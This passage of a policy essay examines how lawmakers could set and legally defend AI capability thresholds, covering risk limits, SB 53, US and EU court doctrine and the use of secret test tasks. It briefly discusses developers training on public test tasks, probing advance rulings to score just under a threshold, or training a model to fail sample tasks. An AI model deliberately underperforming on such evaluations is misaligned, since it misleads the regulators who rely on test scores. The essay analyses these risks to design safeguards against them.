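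Nuclear regulators already use numerical limits. In Britain, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Parliament or a regulator has to choose these limits, but engineers can then check a plant against them because they know how often its parts fail. For example, if a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 starts, and a separate backup fails as often, both will fail about once in a million starts.

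AI has no comparable record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that many uses of AI have no accident history from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and no public consensus on what that rate should be. Unlike pumps, attackers also change their methods when a defence works. Still, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on structured expert judgement too, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes.

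Even industries with good data disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A legislature that copied an existing limit could therefore choose from figures that differ by a factor of up to 100,000. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds.

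Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They chose this threshold to leave a margin of safety before the most severe level. They call the figure provisional and say it roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used, so it does not come from an estimate of harm.

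A threshold of 25 percentage points is easier to test than a 1.5-fold increase. In the laboratory trial, the model group did slightly worse on the three central tasks together, and a simple calculation puts the upper end of the 95 percent range at a rise of about 6 points, well below the threshold. For growing cells alone, the upper end is about 29 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a rise above 25. But the threshold is very permissive when success is rare and the damage enormous. A model could triple novices' success rate from 6.6 percent and stay below the threshold. If there were one attempt a year and each success killed 1,000 people, a model that raised the success rate by 24 points would pass while adding 240 expected deaths a year.

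All these methods need a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Other developers compare a new model with those already on the market, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If a rule lets each new model add 2 points to attackers' success over the previous one, five models in a row can add 10 points without any of them breaking it. California's SB 53 partly prevents this because, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, its exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

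### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

SB 53 comes closest to stating a level of harm in law, at 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 do not explain either number. Treating the two as equivalent implies a value of $20 million for each death or serious injury, which the statute never discusses.

These figures define how bad an incident must be, but a threshold also needs a probability, which SB 53 describes only as a "foreseeable and material risk". Suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year to cause a disaster of this size. If "material" means a 1 percent chance that at least one succeeds, each attempt can have a success rate of at most about 0.05 percent. If it means 10 percent, the limit is about 0.5 percent. Both readings are reasonable, but they would set very different capability thresholds.

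The single-incident rule also excludes much of the harm that the cyber models predict. An AI model that helped criminals commit 200,000 extra frauds of $10,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but each fraud would fall far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, about 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes by less skilled attackers. They compare their yearly total with the threshold only as a rough guide, since a total above $1 billion does not mean that any one attack would meet the statute's test.

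This may be deliberate, because a law on catastrophes need not cover ordinary fraud. But a regulator could not then use total yearly losses to justify a threshold under SB 53. It would need to estimate the chance of very large incidents, the part of the calculation with the least data. Raman and colleagues cite one attempt from biology, a study that estimated that laboratory accidents would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, with up to 80 million deaths. Other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind that wide range.

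### Is this false precision?

Multiplying guesses can produce a number that looks scientific but means little. In the ransomware example, suppose the number of attempts, the damage per success and the link between score and success could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the threshold could be wrong by a factor of almost seven, so it could lie anywhere from 6 percent to above the maximum score. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate and make it look rigorous. They suggest that companies ask different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate.

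A legislature that picks a score without a calculation still makes the same guesses. On the invented numbers above, choosing 50 percent because it is a round number would mean accepting $250 million of extra harm a year, or $2.5 billion if each attack actually cost ten times as much. Koessler and colleagues make this point about AI companies, which already decide how much risk the public bears whenever they release a model. If the legislature writes down its assumptions, a developer can dispute the cost of an attack and a victims' group can dispute the tolerable increase. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing their uncertain estimates lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

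The reply justifies doing the calculation, but not trusting its exact result. A regulator could run the calculation with low, middle and high values for every input and act on conclusions that hold for all of them. If the estimated harm for a score is intolerable even with the low values, strict duties are easy to defend. If it is intolerable only with the high values, the regulator could require more testing instead.

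Better data would narrow the range. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents involving advanced models. But the statute defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as events that cause death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A ransomware attack in which a model helped criminals take $10 million from a company, and nobody was hurt, would usually fall outside the definition. Such attacks are common enough to count. Extending the reporting duty to them, and to failed attempts that developers detect, would give regulators their first real figures on how often attackers use models, how often they succeed and what each success costs.

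## Would a capability threshold set by an agency survive in court?

A developer whose model scores just above a threshold has good reason to sue if that score triggers a costly duty. In the United States, federal judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer considerably to agencies on technical judgements. Whether a threshold survives therefore depends on how Congress words the law, how well the agency explains its number, and whether the judge treats the dispute as about the statute's meaning or the technical evidence.

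### How judges review an agency

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. The Court ended this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that requires courts reviewing a federal agency to decide "all relevant questions of law". An agency's view no longer binds a judge, even on technical subjects, but it can still persuade one, particularly if the agency reasoned carefully, has held the same view since the statute was new, and drew on facts within its expertise.

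Judges set aside an agency's findings and policy choices only if they are "arbitrary" or "capricious", a standard that *Loper Bright* did not change. The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The government had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because drivers could easily detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned that decision because officials had not explained why they didn't just require airbags. An agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the facts support its choice.

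Courts defer most to agencies where the science is uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing power plants, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. It reaffirmed this approach in May 2025 in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. A federal board had published a review of more than 3,600 pages, and a lower court had faulted it for not fully analysing the extra drilling and refining the railway could cause. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges decide what "detailed" means in the statute, but that the agency decides how much detail to include in its review, within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* suggests that the case could restore strong deference to agencies on fact,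 science and policy.

### Defending a score of 60

Suppose Congress regulates any model "capable of materially assisting" a mass-casualty attack and tells an agency to enforce the law, but does not expressly ask it to define the phrase. The agency issues a rule covering any model that scores at least 60 percent on a named test of 200 laboratory problems. A developer whose model scores 63 percent sues.

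| Developer's argument | What it attacks | What the judge asks |
|---|---|---|
| Help is "material" only if it goes beyond what the internet offers | Words | What is the best reading? |
| A model is "capable" only of what it does with its safeguards on | Words | What is the best reading? |
| A score of 63 is too close to 60 to count | Number | Did the agency consider error and explain its approach? |
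| The test is out of date | Number | Did the agency have good reason to rely on it? |
| Nothing supports 60 over 70 | Number | Did the agency connect the cut-off to evidence? |

If the judge agrees that "materially" requires a comparison with what is already available on the internet, and the agency made no such comparison, the rule fails however accurate the test is. If the judge accepts the agency's interpretation of the law, the judge then reviews the threshold it chose much more leniently.

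The developer's point about error has some merit. On a test of 200 independent problems, a model whose true success rate was exactly 60 percent would score 63 percent or more about one time in five. The agency doesn't have to eliminate that error, but it should have explained in the rule who bears it and why. The earlier argument for a cautious threshold would be enough of an explanation if the developer only has to do more testing, but a ban on sales would need a separate one.

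An outdated test is harder to defend. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of a California smog plan because the EPA had relied on old vehicle-emissions data when newer data were available. The AI developer could similarly show that the test's answers had been online for a year before the agency adopted it, so a score of 63 might reflect memorized answers. Judges normally assess a rule on the evidence that existed when the agency issued it, so if the answers leaked later, the developer would do better to challenge the rule's application to its model or the agency's refusal to revise the rule.

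To defend the cut-off, the agency would need evidence about the scores on either side of it. Suppose trials showed that models scoring around 50 added 2 percentage points to novices' success rate, models around 60 added 8, and models around 70 added 9. The agency could point to the jump between 50 and 60. If the gain rose steadily instead, no score would stand out, and the agency would have to justify why the added risk at 60 was the most it would accept. Courts usually let an agency choose a figure within a sensible range, but they expect it to explain how it arrived at the range.

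In *Leather Industries* (1994), the court sent back an EPA limit on chromium in sewage sludge because the EPA hadn't shown that more chromium was dangerous. The EPA had chosen a level that 99 percent of samples in a national survey did not exceed. An agency that set a capability threshold at 60 because last year's best model scored 60 would have the same problem under a statute that required the threshold to be based on danger.

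The agency also has to do this work before it issues the rule, since courts generally don't accept reasons its lawyers supply later. Its file should include trials linking scores to uplift, repeat tests by more than one laboratory, a comparison with other cut-offs, and answers to serious public objections. The biology trials described in the previous section would leave large gaps in that file. *Baltimore Gas* suggests a court might accept those gaps if the agency admitted them and explained why it acted anyway.

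### Is 60 a finding or an interpretation?

The agency would argue that its number is a technical finding, while the developer would argue that it is an interpretation of the word "materially", which a judge should decide without deferring to the agency. The court's choice between these views could decide the case, and the Supreme Court has given little guidance on how to make it.

A Harvard Law Review comment, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), criticizes the Court for spending only a few sentences on why the agency should decide how much detail "detailed" requires. The justices could as easily have decided this themselves. Dividing words between judges and agencies mattered less under *Chevron*, when judges deferred either way. One study the comment cites found that courts upheld two federal agencies about 64 percent of the time under both kinds of review. The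 comment proposes that courts classify words consistently across statutes, so that "detailed" might always be for judges and "feasible" for agencies, but no one yet knows which group "materially" would fall into.

*Seven County* may also be a poor guide to AI rules. Glicksman's paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) contrasts the ruling with the same Court's antagonism towards federal agencies, and notes that the Court has always read this environmental law narrowly. Deference to the agency in that case helped a railway get built, whereas deference to a capability threshold would restrict an industry. A developer could cite another 2025 case, *San Francisco v. EPA*, in which the justices interpreted the Clean Water Act for themselves and ruled against the agency.

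### The small electric motor

A dispute over electric motors better shows how a technical definition might fare. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which it defined partly by frame size under MG1-1987, an industry publication. In 2010 the department issued standards for motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which published MG1-1987, argued that the definition excluded every motor above 1 horsepower and some smaller ones, because the publication's performance tables class them as "medium". The department replied that the definition sets no horsepower limit. It also pointed to manufacturers' catalogues, which advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower in small frames as general-purpose.

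In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), Judge King, writing for a 2–1 majority, upheld the rule because the department's reading of the statute was permissible. That ruling still stands because *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions in force, but a court reviewing a similar rule today would ask which side had the better reading. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that the department could claim an implied power to define the term because Congress put it in charge of standards and tests, but that this argument would probably be less likely to succeed than an appeal to *Chevron* deference was.

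The department might still win on the text, but its own documents would weaken its case. In 2006 it wrote that the relevant frame sizes included motors of up to 3 horsepower, but a year later it wrote that MG1-1987 identifies small induction motors as those of up to 1 horsepower. Under *Chevron* an agency's reading could survive such a change, but now inconsistency makes it less persuasive. An AI agency would have the same difficulty if its final rule described "material" help differently from its early guidance.

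In this case, environmental groups wanted the department to cover motors with enclosed housings, which later editions of the publication treated as general-purpose. The department refused because it read the whole definition as tied to the 1987 edition. An AI law that named one version of a benchmark could likewise stay tied to that version after newer ones were published.

The judges and the department also agreed that if the larger motors fell outside the definition, the entire rule would have to be struck down, because the department had included those motors when it calculated the rule's benefits. If an AI agency justified its biology and hacking thresholds with one estimate of total harm, a developer who successfully challenged either threshold might invalidate both.

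### Telling the agency to define the term

Congress can avoid most disputes over what a term means by expressly authorizing an agency to define it. The majority in *Loper Bright* cited a law requiring companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. Under such a law, a judge checks that the agency stayed within its assigned power and reasoned properly, but does not choose the definition.

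Energy-efficiency law similarly requires the Department of Energy to write test procedures that reflect a product's typical use and are not unduly burdensome to run. If a new test changes the measured efficiency of products, the department must adjust the legal standard to match, based on how products that only just met the old standard perform on the new test. By the same method, if a harder version of an AI test lowered the scores of borderline models by 15 points, a legal threshold of 60 would become 45.

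Manufacturers still sue over these tests. In *Zero Zone* (2016), refrigeration companies challenged both an efficiency standard and the procedure for measuring it, and the appeals court rejected both challenges. The motor manufacturers had instead challenged the definition of a small motor, where the department's legal position was weaker because Congress had given it express power over motor tests and standards but not over that definition.

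Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, doubted that judges were well suited to answer the questions the majority had given them, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". She predicted that courts would "play a commanding role" in all federal regulation, including rules on the development of AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* responds that she probably overstated the effect on AI, because an explicit instruction from Congress to define a term still protects the agency. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also stresses that Congress can still delegate discretion to agencies, and that judges must then respect an agency's reasonable choices.

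For a new AI statute, Kagan's critics seem mostly right, because Congress can still add the necessary sentence. Her warning applies better to older laws that agencies try to stretch to cover AI, and to gaps that nobody foresees. If Congress authorised an agency to update a compute threshold, and developers then found a way to train dangerous models with little compute, a court might not let the agency switch to a capability test. Some of the harm would also occur without a lawsuit, because an agency that expected to lose in court might write a weaker rule.

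### How much Congress can delegate

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give an agency its power to legislate, but the Supreme Court requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some observers expected a stricter test in *Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the charges that fund telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers. The Court kept the existing test by six votes to three. It also rejected the argument that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the charges.

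Congress therefore probably would not have to write a score of 60 into the statute. The phrase "capable of materially assisting" a mass-casualty attack at least identifies the harm the agency is meant to prevent. An instruction to regulate "advanced models" as the agency saw fit would be riskier, because the Court expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, so a careful drafter would provide more guidance than the present test requires.

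The major questions doctrine is the greater danger. Under it, the Court looks for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to strike down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held that an emergency-powers law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so a threshold based on vague statutory wording could lose under either approach.

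*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical case in which Congress creates a licensing system for frontier models and lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" that define them. The agency defines them by compute for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of model that needs little training. A court inclined against regulation might find the phrase "technical conditions" too unclear to support a broader system based on less objective tests. Congress could prevent this by mentioning capability tests in the original statute.

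### Europe and the American states

In the EU, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It also normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation, and it can appeal that court's decision to the Court of Justice on points of law. The designation stays in force meanwhile unless a judge suspends it. EU judges give the Commission discretion over complex technical assessments, but they check that its evidence is accurate, complete and able to support its conclusion. If the Commission fines the developer under the AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

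A ruling under the EU's Digital Markets Act suggests how these disputes might go. That law presumes that a company above certain size thresholds is a "gatekeeper" with extra duties, but lets the company argue otherwise. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried this, and in July 2024 the General Court ruled against it because its evidence did not cast enough doubt on the presumption. The AI Act has similar wording on the 10²⁵ threshold, so a developer just above it would probably need strong test results to rebut the presumption.

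A case the Commission lost in September 2025 bears more directly on capability metrics. The Commission had charged Meta and TikTok supervisory fees based on user numbers. The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in those decisions, when the law required a delegated act. If the Commission used a particular benchmark score to designate AI models without first adopting a delegated act, developers could raise a similar objection.

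California, New York and Illinois have avoided most of these problems by writing their compute and revenue thresholds into statutes, so there is no agency threshold to challenge. Even if a state agency did set one, state courts would review it under their own rules, because *Loper Bright* interprets a federal law. A developer challenging one of these statutes would have to argue that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The federal government might support such a challenge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override the ones it considers burdensome.

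### Drafting a threshold that can be defended

A federal statute could include a clause like this one:

> The Secretary shall by rule define "capable of materially assisting", prescribe tests of capability, and set the score at which each duty begins. The Secretary shall compare the help a model gives with what a person of ordinary skill could achieve without any AI model, and shall state how the rule allows for measurement error.

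Its opening sentence gives the agency express power over the term, the test and the score, which protects the threshold against a challenge under *Loper Bright*. The mention of capability tests helps against a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The required comparison settles the baseline before anyone can sue over it, and gives the agency the guidance that the nondelegation doctrine demands. Congress would still need to state whether testers should switch safeguards off, since developers and regulators are bound to disagree.

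The statute should keep a compute threshold as the first filter, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends, so that testing continues even if a judge strikes down the capability score. The agency should also issue separate rules for biology, hacking and other dangers, each with its own threshold and evidence, to avoid the all-or-nothing problem in the motor case.

Letting developers rebut the result would make a cut-off easier to defend. A score of 60 could create a presumption that a model is dangerous, which the developer could rebut with better evidence, such as a trial in which the model gave novices no useful help. The agency would not have to prove that 60 is right for every model. But it would need enough staff to judge the rebuttals and a deadline for deciding them. Precautions would need to be in place until it decided.

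Congress should also limit how long a rule stays open to challenge. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year period for suing starts only when a rule injures the company bringing the case, so a developer founded in 2032 could challenge a 2027 rule. The Clean Air Act gives companies 60 days to challenge many of the EPA's rules, with an exception for grounds that arise later. An AI statute could copy both the deadline and the exception, so that developers object to a new test early but can still sue if the test's answers leak later.

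## Can a law rest on a test whose contents are secret?

If a regulator publishes all its test tasks, the test will soon be useless, because developers can train their models on the tasks. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. A realistic test of whether a model can help with a pathogen contains hard laboratory problems and their correct answers, which an attacker could use. But a company that may lose a product because of a score has a right to know what the law requires and to dispute the finding, and secrecy makes both harder.

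Even keeping the tasks from the developer is difficult. An outside laboratory that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send every task to those servers and trust the developer not to save it. A law can forbid saving the tasks, or the regulator can run the model on its own machines.

American courts treat the complaint that a company could not know the rule as separate from the complaint that it could not see the evidence, so a regulator can win on one and still lose on the other.

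### Fair notice

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside indecency orders against broadcasters because the policy in force when the programs aired had given them no warning. The commission, which polices indecency on American television, had long treated a single swear word as too fleeting to punish. In 2004 it abandoned that policy and then applied the new one to earlier broadcasts, including two awards shows on Fox and a police drama on ABC with about seven seconds of nudity. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each.

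Justice Kennedy wrote that rules must be clear so that companies know what to do and officials don't enforce the law arbitrarily. He considered a rule vague if nobody can tell which fact the government must prove, but not if that fact is merely hard to prove. A threshold of "50 percent on the agency's test of attacks on company networks, with safeguards off and 50 million tokens per task" would probably be clear enough even if the tasks were secret, but "50 percent on the agency's test", with no description of the test, might not be.

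*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) applied the same principle to a technical rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 for how it disposed of toxic chemicals from old electrical transformers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the agency's reading of its own complicated regulations but cancelled the fine, because the company couldn't have worked out that reading from the text or from the agency's public statements. An agency regulating AI could lose a penalty for the same reason if its rule specified "ordinary software tools" but its testers used a specialised scaffold.

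New tasks of the same kind would not change the rule, but a large increase in the token budget would, because it can greatly raise a model's score. The agency should announce a change like that before applying it.

Secrecy makes arbitrary enforcement easier, because an official could produce almost any score by choosing the tasks after seeing a model's results. The agency could guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the task set before each test. The hash would not reveal the tasks, but a judge could later use it to check that nobody had swapped them.

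### Seeing the evidence

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Ralls notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon in March 2012. CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign purchases, decided that the deal threatened national security, and the President ordered Ralls to sell. Neither let Ralls see the evidence and respond to it. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure.

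That right does not extend to classified information, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* explains. The government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents in November 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, but the order to sell had not changed, according to Mondaq's copy of the same article.

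If an AI law relied on a classified test, such as the NSA's hacking benchmark, a developer could win a case like Ralls's and still never see any of the test's tasks. Its claim might also be weaker if it hadn't yet released the model. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) points out that Ralls had already completed its purchase, whereas most companies notify the committee earlier, when their property rights still depend on the deal going through. A developer already selling access to a model is in much the same position as Ralls, but one waiting for permission to release a model may have no established right to sell access to it, even though it owns the weights. Congress should therefore include a right to see evidence in the statute instead of leaving it to the Constitution.

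### Reading a standard that the law adopts

Laws often adopt a private organisation's technical standard by naming it. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and construction, sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting its standards online. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that posting standards adopted into law, without charge or profit, was fair use, an exception to copyright. In 2026 the Third Circuit extended this reasoning to UpCodes, a for-profit company. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards* (2026), the court stressed that UpCodes posted only the versions adopted into law, and did so to tell people what the law is. The court ruled at an early stage of the case and decided only that UpCodes was likely to win, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026).

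These decisions limit what a copyright owner can stop, but they don't force anyone to publish. A separate federal law comes closer, because it lets an agency adopt an outside document by reference only if the people affected can reasonably obtain it.

If a rule adopted a whole private benchmark, including its tasks, developers could therefore argue that the tasks were part of the law and had to be available, and copyright might not stop someone from posting a leaked copy. A safer rule would adopt only the specification, which describes the skills tested, the conditions and the scoring, and would treat the tasks as a measuring instrument. Licensing exams similarly have a public syllabus and secret questions, but a court might not accept the comparison.

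### A confidential aptitude test

In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a test that would lose its value if people saw it in advance. Ten employees of a power company applied for six jobs maintaining plant instruments. All scored below the pass mark, and the company hired others. Their union challenged the result and asked for the questions, answer sheets and scores.

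The company gave the union its studies of how well the test predicted job performance, an outside consultant's report, sample questions, scoring details, and the scores without names. It offered to show the full test to a psychologist of the union's choice. The union refused, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to give the test directly to the union. The Court rejected that order because it did not protect the test well enough. The order barred the union from letting employees see the questions, but the justices doubted that a court could punish the union for ignoring that restriction.

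The decision shows that American judges take test security seriously, and the company's offer is a good model for an AI regulator. But the case was about a private employer's duties under labour law, not about what the government owes a company it regulates. The company had also checked its test by comparing employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings. Tests of dangerous AI abilities have little evidence of that kind, so a developer has a better reason to ask to see the tasks.

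### A secret formula in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers by comparing their students' progress with the state average, using a formula that belonged to the software company SAS. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the formula secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher had.

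Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' main claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He relied on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. Nobody had kept the samples. The appeals court held that the controllers had a right to test the samples for themselves, and that it was not enough to learn the laboratory's general methods and question its director.

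Smith rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too vague. The teachers knew roughly how it worked and that a low score could lead to dismissal, and a tendency to err does not make a rule vague. They therefore had adequate notice even though the formula was secret, but the district still had no answer to their objection that they lacked access to it.

This was one trial judge's ruling before a full trial. It concerned people's jobs, and a court might give a large company less protection. Parts of the reasoning still apply closely to AI. Smith observed that a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while the teachers' scores used a new and disputed method to measure something intangible. A capability score is more like the teachers' scores. He was also troubled that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, and Epoch's index has the same weakness.

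The ruling is also a warning to any regulator that buys a secret test from a private firm. Smith wrote that if a secret formula prevents a fair hearing, the remedy is to drop the policy and keep the trade secrets protected. Education Week (2017) reported on the settlement that October. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. An AI regulator's contract with its test supplier should let a developer's experts examine the test.

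### Breath-test software

Drivers accused of drunk driving have asked for the source code of the machines that tested their breath. In 2009 Minnesota's highest court let one driver have the code because he had submitted expert evidence explaining how it might contain relevant faults. The court refused another driver who had offered no such explanation. In 2008 New Jersey's highest court upheld the results of a breath-testing machine called the Alcotest after outside software experts had examined its code. The experts had found an error that could affect the result when a driver gave a third sample, and the court ordered a correction.

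These were mostly criminal cases, in which defendants have stronger rights, and a breath machine measures a known chemical, but the New Jersey approach would still suit AI. One thorough review by independent experts could serve every developer, and it might catch faults like the misnamed file in the institutes' joint hacking test. Later challengers would have to point to a particular fault before a judge gave them access, as in Minnesota.

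### What to publish and what to hold back

| Remedy | Helps a developer know the rule | Helps it dispute a result |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification and sample tasks | Yes | Only if the tester departed from the specification |
| Access for cleared lawyers and experts | No | Can reveal faulty tasks and scoring errors |
| Re-test by a second laboratory | No | Can reveal mistakes in running the test, and bad luck if the tasks are new |
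| Release of retired tasks | For later models | Usually too late |

METR already publishes part of its suite and asks developers not to train on it. The public part of Time Horizon 1.1 contains 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the 66 shortest, 28 of the 157 longer ones, and all five AI research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. This shows that a tester can explain its work by publishing about 15 percent of its tasks. But RE-Bench makes up 15 percent of the public tasks and only 2 percent of the full suite, so a developer that practised on the public tasks could misjudge its overall score.

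A regulator should instead choose the public tasks at random from each type and length of task. It could then compare a model's public and private scores to check whether the model had been trained on the public tasks. With 34 public tasks and 194 private ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could be due to chance, so the check would detect such training only if it produced a larger gap.

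Of the government testers, UK AISI comes closest to what a court would want, because it publishes its software and methods while keeping some tasks private. But no developer has yet had a legal penalty to contest.

Expert access to the test tasks matters most when a score is near the threshold. Suppose a model solves 104 of 200 tasks and the duty begins at 50 percent. If the developer's expert showed that nine of the solved tasks were faulty, for example because the answer was in a file the model could read, the score would fall to 95 out of 191, just below the threshold. The expert would need to see the tasks to show this, because a published specification would not reveal such faults.

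The expert would have to be personally bound by a court order, to avoid the weakness in the labour board's order. The expert should also stay out of model training for some time afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of an auditing team under a strict confidentiality agreement. For pathogen tasks, this should be a government site. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before an audit is final, without letting them influence its conclusions. This would resolve many errors without a lawsuit.

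A second test is the closest equivalent to the right in *Banks*, and it can be run without showing the developer any tasks. Unlike a urine sample, a model does not degrade, so the law can require the developer to keep an exact copy of the tested version. The second laboratory should first repeat some of the original tasks, to check the first laboratory's work, and then use new ones. But if the specification is bad, both laboratories will make the same error.

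Outsiders can use retired tasks to judge whether past decisions were sound, and a serious fault could justify reopening a decision. The regulator should never release tasks that would still help someone make a weapon, so biology tests will always depend more on cleared experts.

### When a developer cannot know its own status

A developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, but it cannot run a secret test on its own model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that companies unsure whether a rule covers them may spend too much on compliance, or break the rule by accident and be punished. None of the remedies above fully solves this, because a developer with a perfect specification of the test still would not know its model's score.

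Much of the unfairness disappears if the duty begins only when the developer receives the official result. Until then, the developer would only have to submit the model on time and keep the ordinary precautions in place. But it would still have to plan a release and build safeguards without knowing whether the safeguards were needed.

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it has followed specified steps, even if it turns out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers, and a law could create a different kind for developers. Suppose the regulator publishes 50 sample tasks for a test with a 50 percent threshold. A developer whose model solves 17 or fewer could release it without waiting. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would score that low about one time in 60. The developer would have to certify that it had not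 trained the model to fail the samples, and the protection would end if an official test later put the model above the threshold.

For a model closer to the threshold, the developer needs an advance ruling, in which the regulator runs the secret test and gives a binding answer before release. CFIUS offers a precedent, because companies can notify it before or after completing a deal. In the *Ralls* case, the company completed its purchase first and had to sell. At the time, CFIUS had 30 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation, and the President then had 15 days to decide.

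Thirty days would be enough for most capability tests, given that the EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days. Taking the full 90 days would be a serious drawback in this industry, because the best models' time horizons grow by about 75% in that time on METR's latest trend.

A developer could also abuse advance rulings by submitting one version after another until it learned how to score just under the threshold. The regulator should limit the number of submissions from each training run and say only whether a model scored above or below the threshold. A developer that contests the result would need the exact score, so the regulator should reveal it then.

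The law also has to specify what happens when the office misses a deadline. If models were then approved automatically, a developer could get a dangerous one through by submitting it when the office was busiest. Automatic refusal could keep a harmless product off the market for months because the office was understaffed. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a limited, closely monitored release after the deadline, except where the test concerned weapons that could kill large numbers of people.
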